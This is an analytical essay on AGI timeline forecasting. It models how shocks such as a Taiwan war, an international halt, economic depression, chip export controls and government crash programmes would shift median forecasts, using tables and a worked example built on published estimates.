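A shock can delay AGI only if it happens before AGI arrives, so forecasters have to consider both the shock's yearly probability and how long AGI would otherwise take. Suppose a permanent halt has a 3% chance of starting each year. The chance that no halt starts before AGI arrives is 91% if AGI would otherwise take three years (0.97³), but only 54% if it would take twenty (0.97²⁰). A forecaster who expects AGI in the 2040s should therefore allow much more for a permanent halt than one who expects it in 2029.

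The same goes for boosts, but a short wait also limits what they can save once they start. A war that costs three years costs about three years whether the baseline is six years or twenty-four. Suppose such a war has a 3% chance of starting each year, and a programme that makes progress 1.5 times as fast has a 5% chance. The average effects of each alone are:

| Baseline | Average delay from the war | Average saving from the programme |
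|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 months | 1 month |
| 6 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 years | 11 months | 12 months |
| 24 years | 19 months | 41 months |

With these invented rates, somebody who expects AGI soon should move their forecast slightly later, and somebody who expects it in the 2050s should move theirs earlier. This is a problem for the usual argument for leaving boosts out, which people tend to apply to late forecasts as readily as to early ones. The second result depends on the boost being a lasting increase in speed, since the one-off gain from pooling chips would be far less than 41 months at a 24-year baseline. The table also overstates the damage from war for the shortest baseline. If AGI needs only a few more months of work when the fighting starts, the chips already installed in America are probably enough to complete it.

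The timing of a Taiwan war makes it even less likely to upset short baseline forecasts than a constant rate implies. If the American officials are right, someone who expects AGI by the end of 2027 can almost ignore an invasion, while someone who expects it in 2032 has to account for the years that worry the officials most.

### Fast progress can bring both a ban and a crash programme

So far we have treated shocks as independent of the pace of AI progress, as earthquakes are. Wars may be nearly independent of it, but bans and government projects are not.

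Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey who expected an early restriction on releases pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Experts thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which puts the chance by then at about 31%. Several forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules.

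The argument that fast progress leads to a crash programme is older. *IV. The Project*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. Officials dismissed the bomb until most scientists thought it was possible, and then the Manhattan Project began. Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. But participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop raised a good objection. If progress is very fast and the crucial threshold isn't visible from outside, the government may notice too late to build anything first.

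A government takeover could also slow AI development. The workshop's definition of a government-led project requires the government to decide when training starts and stops, which would let it halt training. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes a scenario in which fear of catastrophe leads Washington to take control of AI development, combining nationalization with heavy regulation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, over 60% of respondents said that nationalizing a leading company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the most advanced AI in fewer hands by 2035. That could mean one well-supplied project or several closed laboratories. Neither source shows whether the net effect would be faster or slower development.

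The link between shocks and fast progress affects the median, though, even if bans and crash programmes are equally likely. In the balanced example, a threefold slowdown and a threefold speed-up each had a 20% chance at any pace of progress, and the median stayed at six years. If both instead happen only in worlds where AGI is due within six years, with a 40% chance each in those worlds, their overall chances are still 20% each, but the median rises to 7.9 years. The bans push AGI past year six in many of those worlds, while the crash programmes only speed up AGI that was coming before year six anyway. The date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, however, moves earlier, from 1.7 years to 1.2.

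No government responds that neatly, and 7.9 is an extreme case, but the direction seems right. The worlds where a crash programme would bring the median forward are those where AGI is due in seven or eight years, and officials in those worlds have less reason to be alarmed.

Forecasts can also cause shocks. Sarma and colleagues list this among the problems of AGI forecasting, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney worry that confident talk of an American project could lead other countries to start their own. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how their dates would change under particular strategic, investment or diplomatic scenarios. Forecasters would then at least not be using the same date for a treaty and an arms race.

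### A war that also starts a mobilization

Berg and Ho suggested that a Taiwan war might lead the US government to pool the country's chips. If it did, pooling would save eleven months to two years, offsetting some or all of the two-to-four-year delay from the chip shortage. AGI would then arrive somewhere between on time and three years late.

The offsetting gain depends on the government wanting AGI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict could easily begin before either side takes AGI seriously. The reasons American officials gave Reuters, purges and an election, are consistent with this because they have nothing to do with AI. A government that didn't take AGI seriously would probably give its chips to weapons and intelligence work, and the war would then delay AGI with no offsetting gain.

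AI could still cause a war later. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A country that believes this and is behind has a reason to act before the gap gets too wide, through sabotage, force or pressing for a treaty. If so, the risk of war is highest in scenarios where AGI is closest, which again moves the median forecast later.

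### Export controls

American limits on chip sales to China are a delaying shock for China and possibly an accelerating one for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits them with helping American companies to a seven-month lead. It adds that looser rules could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Anthropic also calls the controls a great success, but it competes with the Chinese companies they hold back.

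If two or three years' worth of chips is at stake but the lead is only seven months, Chinese developers must be making up much of the shortfall in other ways, perhaps with more efficient software or by learning from American models. The controls have also given China's government a reason to build up its own chipmakers. It has even discouraged imports of Nvidia chips to protect Huawei's sales.

Export controls probably have little effect on the date of the *first* AGI. An American company is most likely to build it, and chips that TSMC can't sell to China go to buyers elsewhere, so the controls may speed up the leader slightly. A forecaster who adds a year to her date for the first AGI because of the controls is mistaking a delay in China for a delay worldwide. The larger effects come later and depend on other shocks. A big Chinese chip industry would shorten derailments, because it would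 keep producing if a war stopped Taiwan's factories and would make an international halt harder to enforce.

### The worked example with sourced numbers

The forecaster's baseline is still a median of six years with a log standard deviation of 0.7. This time her shocks start at random moments, at rates based on the estimates above:

- Losing Taiwan's chips has a 5% chance each year and cuts progress to a quarter of its normal pace for four years, a delay of up to three years.
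- An international halt has a 2.5% chance each year, lasts ten years, and lets research continue at 40% of its normal pace.
- A depression has a 0.5% chance each year and halves the pace for three years.
- A state-led project has a 34% chance overall and brings AGI forward by one year.

The war moves 6.1 percentage points of probability from before year six to after it, the halt moves 2.9, and the depression moves less than half a point. The project moves 3.0 points the other way. Together they raise her median from 6.0 to about 6.9 years, a delay of eleven months. Leaving out the project would make the delay about fifteen months, overstating it by more than a third. The calculation ignores overlaps between shocks, which would change the eleven-month figure by a month or two at most.

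Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Months later, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing Taiwan's chips | 2% | 5% | 12% | 4 to 24 |
| Delay from losing them | 1.8 years | 3 years | 4 years | 6 to 16 |
| Yearly chance of a halt | 2% | 2.5% | 3% | 10 to 12 |
| Chance of a state-led project | 11% | 34% | 61% | 14 to 7 |
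| Time the project saves | −4 months | 1 year | 2 years | 17 to 7 |

The chance of losing Taiwan's chips matters most by far, and the 12% figure comes from the blockade question. Forecasters should shift their timelines two years later if they expect a blockade to last for years, but much less than a year if they expect it to end after a month. If the risk is zero until January 2028 and 5% a year after that, the shift falls from eleven months to eight.

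The range in the halt row is narrow because the published estimates happen to agree, but so few people made them that their agreement is weak evidence. Even at ten times the assumed rate, economic depression would add only about half a year to the timeline.

Shocks can also move the median earlier overall, but only if several inputs are favourable at once. If war and a halt each have a 2% chance per year, either a 34% chance of a project that saves two years or a 61% chance of one that saves one year almost exactly cancels their effect on the median. A 61% chance of a project that saves two years moves the median about eight months earlier. These inputs all fall within the published ranges or the earlier estimates for pooling chips, but saving two full years requires a merger that loses almost no time or staff.

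Shocks move the median less when the baseline is shorter. If the forecaster accepts that AI has doubled the pace of research and moves her median to three years, the same derailments push it back by only about four months. A project that still had time to save six months would reduce that delay to two months.
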